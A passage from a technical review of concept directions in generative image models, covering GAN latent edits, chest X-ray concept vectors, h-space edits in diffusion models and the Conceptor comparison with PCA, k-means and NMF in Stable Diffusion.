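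Some edits also failed on certain faces. The "wrinkles" edit aged adults but had no significant effect on a child, and the lipstick edit did little or nothing to male faces. These failures are a more serious problem for the idea of a concept direction than side effects are, because the same vector changes one image and not another. In BigGAN, one component zoomed in on images of every class the researchers tested, but a component that made images bluer could produce a winter scene for one class and a night scene for another.

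Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, also found that GANSpace's edits can be highly entangled. They improved the edits by replacing PCA with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coordinates instead of merely uncorrelated ones. But Härkönen and colleagues had found that StyleGAN2's principal coordinates were already nearly independent, so statistical independence evidently doesn't guarantee that each coordinate changes a single nameable property.

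### Generators that explain a classifier

*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines the two lines of work by training a generator to show what influences a given classifier. Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, is a coauthor. Unlike TCAV, DISSECT doesn't require the user to choose concepts in advance. An encoder turns an image into a code, and the generator rebuilds the image from this code and an instruction. The instruction specifies which of several unnamed concepts to change and what probability the classifier should assign to the result. Raising that probability step by step produces a sequence of images with more and more of the concept.

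During training, another network receives an image before and after a change and predicts which concept changed. Wrong predictions increase the generator's loss, which trains it to make each concept change the image in a distinct way.

In one test, the researchers trained a smile classifier on biased data in which every smiling face had blond hair or a fringe and no other face had either. DISSECT mainly turned hair blond in one sequence and tried to add a fringe in another. A separate classifier identified the changed concept from the images with 95.0% accuracy for DISSECT and 18.7% for an earlier method that the researchers had adapted to handle several concepts. DISSECT's training rewards almost the same thing, which gives it an advantage on this measure.

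DISSECT is trained to produce consistent changes, without computing a CAV or adding a fixed vector to the code, so these changes don't show that an ordinary generator has concept directions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also caution that the concepts DISSECT finds may not all be meaningful, and they did not test the concepts with people.

### Chest X-rays

Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, applied Kim and colleagues' method directly to a generative model, an autoencoder trained only to compress and rebuild chest X-rays. For each medical finding, they trained a CAV on the latent codes of 250 X-rays with the finding and 250 without it. They then added the CAV to an X-ray's code, or subtracted it, and decoded the result.

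This worked for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), where adding the vector made the heart larger and subtracting it made the heart smaller. For smaller findings, such as nodules and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), the edits often made no meaningful change.

To measure this, the researchers compared the region that changed with a box marking the finding. The table gives the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The baseline, Latent Shift, follows the gradient of a separate classifier for each X-ray instead of using one vector for all X-rays.

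| Finding | Averaged CAV (NIH data) | Latent Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| Mass | 0.064 | 0.141 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.050 | 0.143 |
| Atelectasis | 0.039 | 0.096 |
| Nodule | 0.0004 | 0.009 |

Even the good result for cardiomegaly depended on the data. An averaged CAV from a second collection of X-rays, CheXpert, scored only 0.219.

The vectors for atelectasis contained more than noise, since the averaged vectors from the two collections had a cosine of 0.41, while their cosines with random vectors were close to zero. Maksudov and colleagues see this as evidence that the vectors captured the concept, but it shows only that the direction can be used to detect atelectasis in both collections. They suggest that it could not be used to add atelectasis to an X-ray because the autoencoder reproduces small details poorly and because small findings occur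 in different parts of the lung, whereas the heart is always in about the same place. The second reason is plausible, since a CAV can encode position, and such a vector would add the finding to the same places in every X-ray.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried a stronger generator. They trained StyleGANs on skin photos and chest X-rays, together with encoders that give each image a separate $w$ for each of 14 layers. They moved these codes along a concept activation direction in increasingly large steps and looked for regions that changed early and kept changing. They used a range of steps because too small a step may change nothing visible, and too large a step may also alter correlated features. In their examples, the changes stayed within distinct anatomical regions, but they did not report an overlap measure like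 the one in the table.

### Why these generators are easy to edit

The successful edits share three conditions, although no experiment here varied them one at a time. The first is a compact code that determines nearly the whole image. Schaerf argues that this led people to expect a latent space to be smooth, organized and relevant to the entire output. Compression also limits the possible edits. In the X-ray autoencoder, no vector can add a nodule that the decoder cannot draw. Real photos are also harder to edit than generated ones, because someone must first find a code that reproduces them. When Shen and colleagues tried this with PGGAN, the reconstructions were poor, and East Asian faces tended to come out looking Western.

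The second condition is that the training images are aligned and show one kind of thing. In the face photos used to train StyleGAN2, the head is always in the same place, so Härkönen and colleagues found no component that moved it sideways. A smile direction therefore works without any step to locate the mouth. Shen and colleagues expect scenes to need a more general method, since a scene generator must also arrange separate objects.

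Third, the generator turns a code into an image in a single pass, so an intervention requires only one addition to the code, unlike in a diffusion model. Fang and colleagues compared StyleGAN codes with those of a diffusion autoencoder, which rebuilds an image from a compact code plus noise. The StyleGAN codes predicted skin concepts better, perhaps because the diffusion autoencoder held some of the relevant information in the noise rather than the code.

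## Directions in the bottleneck of diffusion models trained on faces

The noise a diffusion model starts from can determine the whole image, as the input code does in a GAN. This happens when the DDIM sampler runs without adding fresh noise between steps. Running DDIM backwards from a photo gives starting noise that reproduces the photo almost exactly, which is much easier than finding a GAN code for it.

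The starting noise is a poor place to add a concept vector. It has as many values as the image, and training does not organize them by content. Changing the noise to fit a text description tends to distort the image or make the wrong edit. The bottleneck activations are more promising, but they change at each timestep, and skip connections carry information around the bottleneck, so no single activation determines the whole image. A diffusion model therefore has no single set of values that is both complete and easy to edit.

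In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2023) treated the U-Net's bottleneck activations at all timesteps as the latent space, which they named h-space. They edited images by adding a vector $\Delta h_t$ to the activation $h_t$ at each step of the edit. They claimed that h-space has much the same useful properties as a GAN's latent space.

### The asymmetric editing rule

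At each step, DDIM uses the predicted noise $\epsilon$ twice. It first estimates the finished image, $P_t$, and then adds back the right amount of noise for the next step, $D_t$:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t, \qquad P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon$$

The method of Kwon and colleagues, Asyrp (short for asymmetric reverse process), makes one prediction with $\Delta h_t$ added to the bottleneck and one without. It uses the altered prediction for $P_t$ and the original for $D_t$:

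$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t\big(\epsilon(x_t \mid h_t + \Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon(x_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

They adopted this rule because altering both terms nearly cancels the edit. If the prediction changes by $\Delta\epsilon$ in both places, $x_{t-1}$ changes by

$$\left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right)\Delta\epsilon$$

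Halfway through the usual schedule of 1,000 steps, the factor in brackets is about −0.005. Altering $P_t$ alone leaves only the second term, which makes the factor about −0.96, or about 180 times larger in magnitude.

This proves that one step has a small effect, but not that an ordinary edit fails. The denoiser's whole prediction is multiplied by the same small factor at every step, and it still determines the picture because the steps add up. Haas and colleagues also edited images without the asymmetric rule, so the rule probably amplifies edits but is not required to make them.

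Asyrp edits only the early part of generation, when the image's broad content is still forming. For a smile, it adds the vector from $t = 1000$ down to $t = 513$. Larger changes get more steps, so the edit that turns a photo into a Pixar-style face continues to $t = 446$. In the face model, the sampler adds fresh noise below $t = 167$, which improves fine detail without changing the content much.

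To find $\Delta h_t$, Kwon and colleagues trained a small network for each attribute and left the diffusion model unchanged. The training used CLIP, comparing the change in the image with the change between two texts, such as "face" and "smiling face":

$$L = 1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}$$

Here $\Delta I$ is the difference between CLIP's vectors for the edited and original images, and $\Delta T$ is the difference between its vectors for the two texts. A second term penalizes changes to the image. Training took about 20 minutes with 1,000 images.

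This small network receives $h_t$ as input, so it can produce a different vector for every face. Most of the published Asyrp edits therefore don't show whether a single fixed vector works, which Kwon and colleagues tested separately.

### The evidence for four properties

Adding the vectors $\Delta h_t$ optimized to make one person smile made other faces smile too. Applying a change to the predicted noise that was optimized for the same purpose distorted the other faces. Averaging the small network's vectors over 20 images produced almost the same effect as using the vectors computed for each face.

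Scaling the vector changed the strength of the smile gradually. A negative multiple reduced the smile, although the network had been trained only to add smiles. Vectors also combined, so adding those for "young" and "sad" made a face both younger and sadder.

To test robustness, the researchers added random vectors of the same length as the smile vector. The faces stayed realistic and changed only slightly, whereas the corresponding change to the predicted noise ruined them. Random vectors three times as long produced a variety of visible changes, still without severe damage. The experiment also serves as a control, because it shows that adding a vector of the same length as the smile vector is not enough to produce a smile.

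Finally, they averaged the vectors over the timesteps of the edit as well as over images. Adding this one vector at every step again gave similar results. This is the closest counterpart to a GAN direction, since the same vector makes the edit for all faces and at all steps.

The evidence for these properties is mostly a few example images. The researchers did not measure how often the averaged smile vector worked, or how much it changed age or gender. They did have 80 people compare Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole diffusion model for each attribute. Participants preferred Asyrp overall in 94.9% of comparisons for smiling and sad faces, and in 76.8% for churches. But these edits used the vectors that the small network computed for each image, not an averaged vector.

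The appendix also reports limits to this consistency. The vectors for individual timesteps moved further from the overall average as generation went on, and the averaged vector sometimes altered details such as hair. The differences were larger for styles that were absent from the training photos and need a longer edit. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the vectors become less consistent towards the end of generation.

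They also tried training edits at other layers, but the bottleneck worked best in this network. The first six layers produced hardly any visible change. The layers just before and after the bottleneck could produce the desired edits, though good settings were hard to find, and most later layers produced severe artifacts. Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues found, however, that swapping the bottleneck activation in Stable Diffusion had almost no effect.

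### Principal components and directions for one image

Haas and colleagues studied h-space with simpler vectors that don't require training a network with CLIP. Their face model has a bottleneck of 512 channels on an 8×8 grid, or 32,768 numbers per timestep. They ran PCA on the bottleneck's activations for randomly generated faces, much as GANSpace does for GAN codes.

Some of the leading PCA components changed a face's pose, gender, age or smile. Random vectors of the same length did not produce such clear changes. PCA uses no labels for these properties, so the result suggests that properties people can name account for much of the variation in this bottleneck. But PCA components later did much worse in a text-to-image model.

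Haas and colleagues also looked for directions suited to a particular image. They used the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which each number in the denoiser's output changes with each number in the bottleneck. Its singular value decomposition ranks directions by their effect on the output, so a small step along the top-ranked direction changes the output more than an equally small step along any other.

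The Jacobian depends on the image, so this method can find an edit that averaging over many faces would hide. But a direction found for one face may not have the same effect on others. The method also ranks directions only by the size of the change they cause, so the top direction may not match anything a person would name.

### Fewer examples than in the starting noise

To find directions for concepts chosen in advance, Haas and colleagues generated faces, labelled them with a classifier, and computed difference-of-means vectors from the bottleneck activations. Vectors computed in the same way from the starting noise needed far more examples.

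A calculation shows how badly the starting noise suits this method. A colour image of 256×256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, and so does its starting noise. Each number has a variance of one, so the averages of two groups of $n$ images differ by chance alone by a vector of length

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 196{,}608}{n}}$$

With 1,000 images in each group, the random part of the vector has a length of about 20. If half of all faces have the attribute, the true difference between the averages has a length of at most about 1.6, and reaches that only if a flat plane separates the two groups perfectly. Even then, the true part would be as long as the random part only with about 154,000 images per group, and the vector would still point 45 degrees away from the true direction. For a GAN code of 512 numbers, about 400 images per group would give the same accuracy.

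The bottleneck has many more numbers than a GAN code, but they tend to vary together, and the earlier layers have already extracted much of the image's content. Both facts probably help the averages converge on a useful direction with fewer examples.

### Glasses without ageing

A vector that is easy to estimate can still be entangled with other attributes. Haas and colleagues measured this by scoring faces with CLIP for several attributes before and after each edit. Their direction for glasses raised the glasses score by less than half as much as it changed the scores for age and gender. InterFaceGAN's direction for eyeglasses in PGGAN was similarly entangled with gender, which suggests that correlations in celebrity photos are at least part of the cause.

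To remove such side effects, they used the same projection as InterFaceGAN, subtracting the part of one direction that lies along another. When two concepts' vectors aren't perpendicular, removing the second concept can bring back part of the first. Suppose the glasses vector $g$, the age vector $a$ and the gender vector $m$ all have length one, with $g \cdot a = 0.4$, $g \cdot m = 0.5$ and $a \cdot m = 0.5$. Subtracting $0.4a$ from $g$ removes age. The remaining vector has a dot product of 0.3 with $m$, so subtracting $0.3m$ removes gender but brings back an age component of −0.15.

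Choosing both amounts together solves this. Here $g - 0.2a - 0.4m$ is perpendicular to both $a$ and $m$, since its product with $a$ is $0.4 - 0.2 - 0.2 = 0$ and its product with $m$ is $0.5 - 0.1 - 0.4 = 0$. Its length is 0.85, so most of the glasses vector remains.

The table gives the changes in CLIP's scores that Haas and colleagues measured when they added glasses with the original direction and with the projected one.

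| Score | Original direction | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Hat | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Projection worked very well for age and gender, and it also strengthened the effect on glasses. But the hat score now changed almost as much as the glasses score. Projection protects only the concepts that the user names, and subtracting a vector also adds the opposite of anything else it contains. If older faces in the data wore fewer hats, for example, subtracting the age vector could add hats. Haas and colleagues' figures don't show whether this is why the hat score changed.

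Scoring the images with CLIP adds some uncertainty. CLIP may score a face as older just because it has glasses. This can't explain most of the original direction's effect on age, because the projected direction raised the glasses score slightly more than the original did but changed the age score by only 0.13. The hat score is harder to interpret without looking at the images, since CLIP might also give a high hat score to something that only resembles a hat.

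Haas and colleagues also swapped bottleneck activations between images and found that h-space is not a complete latent code. Part of what determines a face remains in the noisy image and reaches the output by other routes. This can be useful for editing, because adding a vector to the bottleneck does not change that part at first. However, some properties may therefore have no good direction in the bottleneck. Kwon and colleagues noticed that Asyrp seldom changes the overall style of an image or the objects around its main subject.

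### Churches and bedrooms

Haas and colleagues reported that the principal components were less interpretable in models trained on churches and bedrooms. One likely reason is that the face photos are aligned, so a vector with separate entries for each position in the 8×8 grid can strengthen a smile where the mouth is. A window or a bed can be anywhere in a picture, so the same vector may affect different objects in different pictures.

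Such models may still have directions for concepts. Asyrp made churches look Gothic or wooden, or like department stores, and in the examples Kwon and colleagues show, vectors averaged over 20 images worked about as well as vectors for each image. They used CLIP to guide their small network toward a chosen concept, whereas PCA finds whatever varies most. In a church model, that may be a mix of camera angle, layout and several other things.

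Kwon and colleagues also tried a model trained on ImageNet, which covers 1,000 kinds of object. They could still make edits, such as turning oranges into apples, but found that a single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange had different activations. They had to collect similar images before they could learn an edit. For a varied dataset, a vector may work only within a group of similar pictures.

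### How many directions people could name

The researchers selected the examples in these papers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, instead reported how many of their directions people could interpret. They trained a module to make a fixed number of distinct changes in the bottleneck, together with a network that predicts which change was made, and how strong it was, from the images before and after.

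With only this training and a penalty on changed pixels, the module learned to turn every image into the same meaningless pattern, because such patterns are easy to tell apart. So the researchers added a discriminator, as in a GAN, to keep the edited images realistic.

Sixteen people with experience in computer vision then rated the directions, with two people rating each one. They gave a direction a mark of 1 only if it changed all eight example images smoothly, consistently and in a way that was easy to interpret. This criterion is close to a test for coherent semantic change, though it doesn't require other properties to stay the same.

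| Training images | Directions | Average mark | Accuracy of the predicting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 32 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Anime faces | 128 | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Celebrity faces | 256 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Dogs | 256 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

For celebrity faces, the network identified the direction 93% of the time, but the average score from people was only 0.28, so many of the changes were distinct but not coherent or easy to name. Zhang and colleagues asked for more directions than they expected the data to contain, which lowers the average. Even so, 28% of the 256 directions is about 72, a large number for a method that uses no labels.

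They also repeated Kwon and colleagues' test of averaging. In two example edits of real faces, vectors for each image had nearly the same effect as averages over 20 images and averages over timesteps. They did not rate random directions for comparison, saying these would produce unrealistic images. Kwon and colleagues had found that random vectors in h-space leave faces realistic, so the disagreement may be due to the length of the vectors.

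### From the noisy image to the bottleneck

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, asked which changes to a noisy image have a large effect on the bottleneck. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the bottleneck activation with respect to the noisy image $x_t$. A small change $v$ to the image then changes the bottleneck by $u = Jv$. They measure the size of $v$ by the length of $u$:

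$$\lVert v\rVert_{\text{pb}}^2 = \lVert Jv\rVert^2 = v^T J^T J v$$

Mathematicians call this a pullback metric, because it carries the distances in one space back to another. As an example, suppose the image and the bottleneck have two numbers each, and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A step of length one in the image along $(1, 1)$ changes the bottleneck by $(2.83, 0)$, twice as much as a step of the same length along $(1, -1)$, which changes it by $(0, 1.41)$. The singular value decomposition of $J$ finds these pairs of directions, one in the image and one in the bottleneck, and orders them from largest effect to smallest. For the real model, Park and colleagues kept the top 50 pairs.

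The researchers edited an image by changing $x_t$ at a single timestep. To get cleaner results, they added a multiple of the change that $v$ causes in the denoiser's output, $\epsilon(x_t + v) - \epsilon(x_t)$, instead of adding $v$ itself. The edits changed properties such as age, species and facial expression. Random directions badly damaged the images, but a random direction projected onto the space of the top 50 directions changed properties such as pose without distortion. So the few directions that strongly affect the bottleneck correspond to changes in content, while most other directions in the noisy image do not.

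The 50 directions are specific to one image at one timestep. To reuse a direction on another image, Park and colleagues converted it to a bottleneck direction, projected it onto the other image's 50 bottleneck directions, and converted the result back. The transferred edit had the same meaning at the start of generation, $t = T$, but worked poorly at $t = 0.6T$.

They explain the difference by comparing the bottleneck directions of 15 images. The spaces spanned by these directions were most similar across images at the start of generation and became less similar later. An earlier paper by the same group, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), compared 100 images at the start. The strongest directions of different images matched much better than random directions did, so the researchers could average the matching ones into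 directions for all images. Later in generation, no small set of directions dominated, which made such averages hard to define.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Asyrp, which used one averaged smile vector down to about $t = 0.5T$. Asyrp adds a vector to the bottleneck directly, whereas Park and colleagues can only make bottleneck changes that some small change to the noisy image would cause. Even if their edits fail to transfer, adding a fixed vector to the bottleneck could still work.

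The space of strong directions stayed fairly similar across timesteps in models trained on faces or flowers, but changed much more in a model trained on ImageNet. This fits the finding that principal components are easier to interpret for faces, and it suggests that using one vector for all timesteps is a better approximation in a face model than in a general one.

Even in faces, some directions remained entangled. One that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, which Park and colleagues attribute to the lack of bearded women in the training photos. In Stable Diffusion, some directions changed pictures abruptly instead of gradually, and those from the very start of generation often changed them drastically and unexpectedly.

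### What depends on the timestep

The effect of an edit depends on when it is made during generation. Park and colleagues found that early edits changed coarse properties such as age and species, while edits at $0.6T$ changed finer ones such as nose colour and expression. A frequency analysis also showed that the directions shifted from broad patterns to fine detail during generation.

In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), linear classifiers identified gender, age and race from the bottleneck of two diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion. The classifiers became steadily more accurate as the timesteps approached the clean image. A concept may therefore be easiest to detect at timesteps when it is too late to change it.

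*Critical windows* (2024) shows that Stable Diffusion 2.1 fixes the gender of a portrait within a narrow range of timesteps. The researchers generated 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, added noise up to a chosen timestep and denoised the images again. With noise up to step 80, CLIP assigned the new image the same gender as the original more than 80% of the time. With noise up to step 84, agreement fell to roughly 50%, about chance. The experiment did not add vectors, but a gender vector would presumably be most effective before or during that range of timesteps.

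Raw activations also vary more than trained edit vectors do. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) and *SCALEX* (2025) both accept that a carefully trained vector can work across timesteps, but describe activations taken directly from the bottleneck as noisy and dependent on the timestep. Both therefore use a latent consistency model, a version of the generator that predicts the finished image in one step, and record one bottleneck activation per image. A vector computed from these activations still has to be tested in the ordinary model, which takes many steps.

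The length of the activation matters as well as its direction. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, point out that adding a vector usually changes this length:

$$\lVert h_t + \lambda\Delta h_t\rVert^2 = \lVert h_t\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\,(h_t \cdot \Delta h_t) + \lambda^2\lVert\Delta h_t\rVert^2$$

If $h_t$ has length 10 and the vector is perpendicular to it with length 3, adding the vector gives a length of 10.4, and adding three times the vector gives 13.5. The lengths of the bottleneck and skip activations normally rise and fall together, and breaking this relation produces visible artifacts. This could be one reason large edits look worse than small ones.

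GeoNaviDiff rotates the activation instead, which keeps its length constant. To learn the rotation, it takes an edit from StyleGAN, adds the same noise to the images before and after the edit, and measures the rotation between their bottleneck activations. A network then learns to predict this rotation from the desired edit, the timestep and the activation of the photo being edited. Sun and colleagues report more faithful and more selective edits than the methods they compared it with. Their results are compatible with the finding that an averaged smile vector works on many faces, but their method doesn't use a single smile vector for every image.

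## Clustering and factorisation vectors tested in Stable Diffusion

Unlike a face model, Stable Diffusion can draw almost anything a caption describes. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (Chefer, Lang and colleagues, 2024) tested k-means, PCA and NMF, the three methods researchers use to split up a classifier's activations, in Stable Diffusion. They served as baselines for the paper's own method, Conceptor, which describes a concept as a weighted sum of words. Conceptor reproduced the model's images better than the baselines did, and removing a PCA component usually caused no change that a person could name. This seems to conflict with PCA's success on faces, but the two experiments differed in several ways, some of which could explain the failure even if Stable Diffusion has concept directions.

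### The missing class score

Chefer and colleagues give two reasons why ACE, ICE and CRAFT do not carry over directly to a diffusion model. One is that these methods mostly rely on convolutional classifiers with no negative activations, whereas a diffusion U-Net's activations can be negative. This is a problem only for NMF, since k-means and PCA accept negative values.

The other reason, which applies to all of them, is that they need a class prediction to rank concepts, and a generator doesn't make one. They measure how much the prediction shifts or use saliency methods to trace it back to the input. TCAV also needs a class prediction, because it differentiates a single number, the class logit, along a vector.

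A denoiser outputs a whole grid of numbers. In Stable Diffusion, the grid for a 512×512 image has 4×64×64 entries, as *Exploring the Representation Manifolds of Stable Diffusion* (2023) records, or 16,384 numbers. If $J$ is the Jacobian of this output with respect to a layer's activation, then differentiating along a vector $v$ gives the list $Jv$, with 16,384 rates of change. To turn the list into one sensitivity, someone has to choose a function $g$ that scores the output:

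$$S = \nabla g \cdot Jv$$

A classifier comes with its own $g$, but for a generator we have to choose one, and the sensitivity depends on the choice. It could be the similarity to a phrase according to CLIP, or the output of a separate smile classifier. Suppose the output has only two numbers and $Jv = (0.3, -0.2)$. A scorer with the gradient $(1, 0)$ gives a sensitivity of 0.3, so the vector adds the concept according to that scorer. A scorer with the gradient $(0.5, 1)$ gives $0.15 - 0.2 = -0.05$, which means the same vector removes some of it.

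The length of $Jv$ requires no scorer, and Haas and colleagues used this kind of measure to rank directions for a single face. But a length has no sign and doesn't show what changed.

The denoising error that training minimizes is probably the nearest thing a diffusion model has to a class logit, and Conceptor trains on it. Differentiating this error along a vector shows whether a small step in that direction would help the model reconstruct a particular image. However, the error on a picture of a bird depends on the branch and the sky as well as the bird.

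Researchers can avoid the problem by generating the same picture twice, with and without the change to the activations, and comparing the results. Someone has to judge the pictures, but the comparison shows the effect of a full-sized change after all the denoising steps, whereas TCAV's derivative gives only the slope at one point.

### Rebuilding activations from 50 components

Chefer and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 188 concepts. These included 28 professions, ten emotions, ten actions, ten everyday classes such as "bird", and 30 elaborate prompts such as "marketplace colors of Marrakech". The remaining 100 were drawn at random from a database of common knowledge.

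For each concept, the researchers generated 100 images and recorded the U-Net's intermediate activations at different timesteps. They used PCA, k-means or NMF to split these activations into 50 components, the same as the number of words that Conceptor uses.

They then generated 100 test images of the same concept from new starting noise. During generation, they projected the U-Net's activations onto the components and rebuilt them from the result. The rebuilt activations went to the next block and, through the skip connections, to the expanding half of the network. For PCA, rebuilding an activation $a$ normally means computing

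$$\hat a = \mu + \sum_{j=1}^{50} \big(v_j \cdot (a - \mu)\big)\, v_j$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $v_j$ are the components. For k-means, they replaced each activation with the nearest cluster centre.

For NMF, they set all negative values to zero, both when fitting the components and when generating images. An activation of $(2, -2, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0, 1)$. If the values were spread evenly around zero, this would discard half of the activation's squared length before the factorization began.

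The table compares the resulting images with those that Stable Diffusion makes normally. CLIP similarity here compares two images, not an image and a text. The table also includes two methods that describe a concept in words. PEZ searches for a prompt that reproduces the training images, and BLIP-2, a captioning model, here writes one sentence for the average training image.

| Method | CLIP similarity (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID, all concepts together (lower is better) |
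|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 sentence | 78.7 | 0.57 | 23.7 |
| PEZ | 79.1 | 0.56 | 18.2 |
| NMF | 80.0 | 0.53 | 21.6 |
| K-means | 82.5 | 0.53 | 21.3 |
| PCA | 83.0 | 0.53 | 19.8 |
| Conceptor | 86.2 | 0.44 | 9.8 |

The FID between the training and test images was 7.1. Stable Diffusion generated both sets from the ordinary prompts, and they differ only in their starting noise. An FID of 7.1 is therefore roughly the best score one could expect, and Conceptor comes close to it.

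PCA did best of the three factorization methods, but its half-point lead over k-means in CLIP similarity is small compared with the standard deviation of about 8 points between concepts. In classifiers, NMF had preserved predictions almost as well as PCA and better than k-means. In Stable Diffusion, it came last on CLIP similarity and FID, perhaps because negative values were discarded.

These scores measure how much of the original picture each method preserves. The factorization methods left the concept's name in the prompt and replaced activations inside the network with approximations at many timesteps, so errors could accumulate. Conceptor replaced the name in the prompt and ran the network as usual. Conceptor's lower FID therefore doesn't show that PCA's components are poor directions. With enough components, PCA would rebuild every activation exactly and reproduce the original images,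 but the first five components would be the same as before and no easier to name.

### A concept as a weighted sum of words

Before Stable Diffusion's text encoder processes a prompt, it looks up a vector for each token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Conceptor builds an artificial token $w^*$ from these vectors:

$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

To find the weights, Chefer and colleagues train a small two-layer network that receives a token's vector and outputs its weight. In each training step, they add noise to some of the 100 concept images, and Stable Diffusion predicts this noise from a prompt that contains the weighted sum of tokens in place of the concept's name. They then adjust the small network's parameters to reduce the prediction error. A second loss term rewards weights for which the sum of the top 50 tokens points in nearly the same direction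 as the sum of the whole vocabulary. Training takes at most 500 steps. To speed up training, they keep only the 5,000 tokens whose CLIP vectors are most similar to the average training image.

Computing the weights from the word vectors improves CLIP similarity because similar words then get similar weights. When Chefer and colleagues instead learned a separate weight for every token, similarity on the professions fell from 87.0 to 78.0. Using the 50 words that CLIP matched best to the images gave 80.1.

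The word lists were fairly stable. With new training images and a new random start, about 80% of the top ten words stayed the same for concrete concepts and 72% for abstract ones. Across all 50 words, the overlap was 58% for concrete concepts and 51% for abstract ones.

To explain a single image, the researchers remove one word at a time and generate the image again from the same noise. If the old and new images are nearly identical by CLIP similarity, they discard the word. Usually only a few words remain. One image of a snake was reduced to "twisted" and "gecko", and a picture of sweet peppers to "pepper" and "fingers", apparently because of the shape. For 67 of 100 "painter" images, the remaining words included the name of at least one famous artist, although the prompt had named no one.

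In the user study, participants saw six images of a concept and chose which of three descriptions best captured all the features in them. Of the 160 responses across eight concepts, 70% favoured Conceptor, 26.9% the BLIP-2 caption and 3.1% PEZ. The study left out PCA, k-means and NMF, which produce no text, so it doesn't show whether people can interpret their components.

Each of Conceptor's words is also a direction, since changing its weight moves the artificial token along the word's vector. Lowering the weight of "stork" in "crane" changed the structure of a construction crane, so the model had mixed the bird's shape into the machine. Raising or lowering the weight of "nerdy" in "professor" affected baldness, glasses, the suit and the library in the background. This direction is entangled by the test for a coherent change, though people may well think of these features together.

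The effect of a word also depends on the other words in the sum. The token "link" alone produces Link, the video game character, but in the sum for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides. A readable name therefore doesn't guarantee a predictable effect. Conceptor also can't treat a multi-token phrase, such as "palm tree", as a single element.

Most of these examples show one image per word. Chefer and colleagues come closest to testing whether a word's effect is consistent across images in their work on reducing social biases. They lowered the weights of words such as "men" for professors and "woman" and "wife" for nurses, and showed the results for eight starting noises per concept. The gender balance changed while other features mostly stayed the same. The test was small, and for some concepts it changed the weights of several words at once.

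### Twenty components judged by eye

The researchers evaluated PCA in a separate experiment with four concepts: "painter", "bird", "happiness" and "marketplace colors of Marrakech". For each, they removed the top five principal components one at a time and regenerated the test images. They report that most components are hard to interpret and "do not demonstrate a coherent semantic change across the different test images".

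This is the right question, but twenty components are a small sample of the 9,400 that PCA extracted for the 188 concepts. The researchers inspected the pictures themselves and don't report how many components passed. They also didn't remove random vectors for comparison. A fair control would have to subtract a random vector as long as the component's contribution to the activation, because an activation normally has almost no length along any one random direction.

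Chefer and colleagues extended their verdict on PCA to k-means and NMF without showing any components from those two methods. That is a large step, because PCA is the least suitable of the three to represent the others. They chose it because it reconstructed the images best. In ICE's tests on classifiers, PCA also preserved predictions best, but people found its components the hardest to recognize.

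Removing a component is also a poor test of whether it has a consistent effect. Suppose a principal component perfectly represents smiling, and three faces have coordinates of 3, 0 and −3 along it, measured from the average face. Removing the component sets all three coordinates to zero, which moves the first and third faces in opposite directions and leaves the second unchanged, while adding 3 moves every face the same way.

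| Face | Coordinate | After removing the component | After adding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3 | 0: the smile fades | 6: the smile widens |
| Neutral | 0 | 0: nothing changes | 3: the face smiles |
| Frowning | −3 | 0: the frown fades | 0: the frown fades |

Someone who looked only at the removals would see one face become less happy, one stay the same and one become happier, and would probably conclude that the component had no coherent meaning. The same would happen with a pose component, because removing it would turn some heads left and others right.

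If the researchers did not subtract the average activation beforehand, the first component would point roughly towards the average, and removing that component would delete much of what all the images share. Either way, a component can fail this test and still be a good direction for steering.

Chefer and colleagues did not test a supervised vector in this experiment either. They discuss TCAV as earlier work, but their baselines all find components without labels. A vector computed from pictures with and without birds might have worked where the components failed.

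### PCA on faces and PCA in Stable Diffusion

The table sets the experiment of Haas and colleagues, who ran PCA on a face model's bottleneck, beside the one in Stable Diffusion.

| | Face model | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Images for PCA | Random faces, all aligned | 100 images of one concept |
| Activations | Bottleneck only | Intermediate layers, including skip connections |
| Change | Adding or subtracting a multiple of a component | Removing a component |
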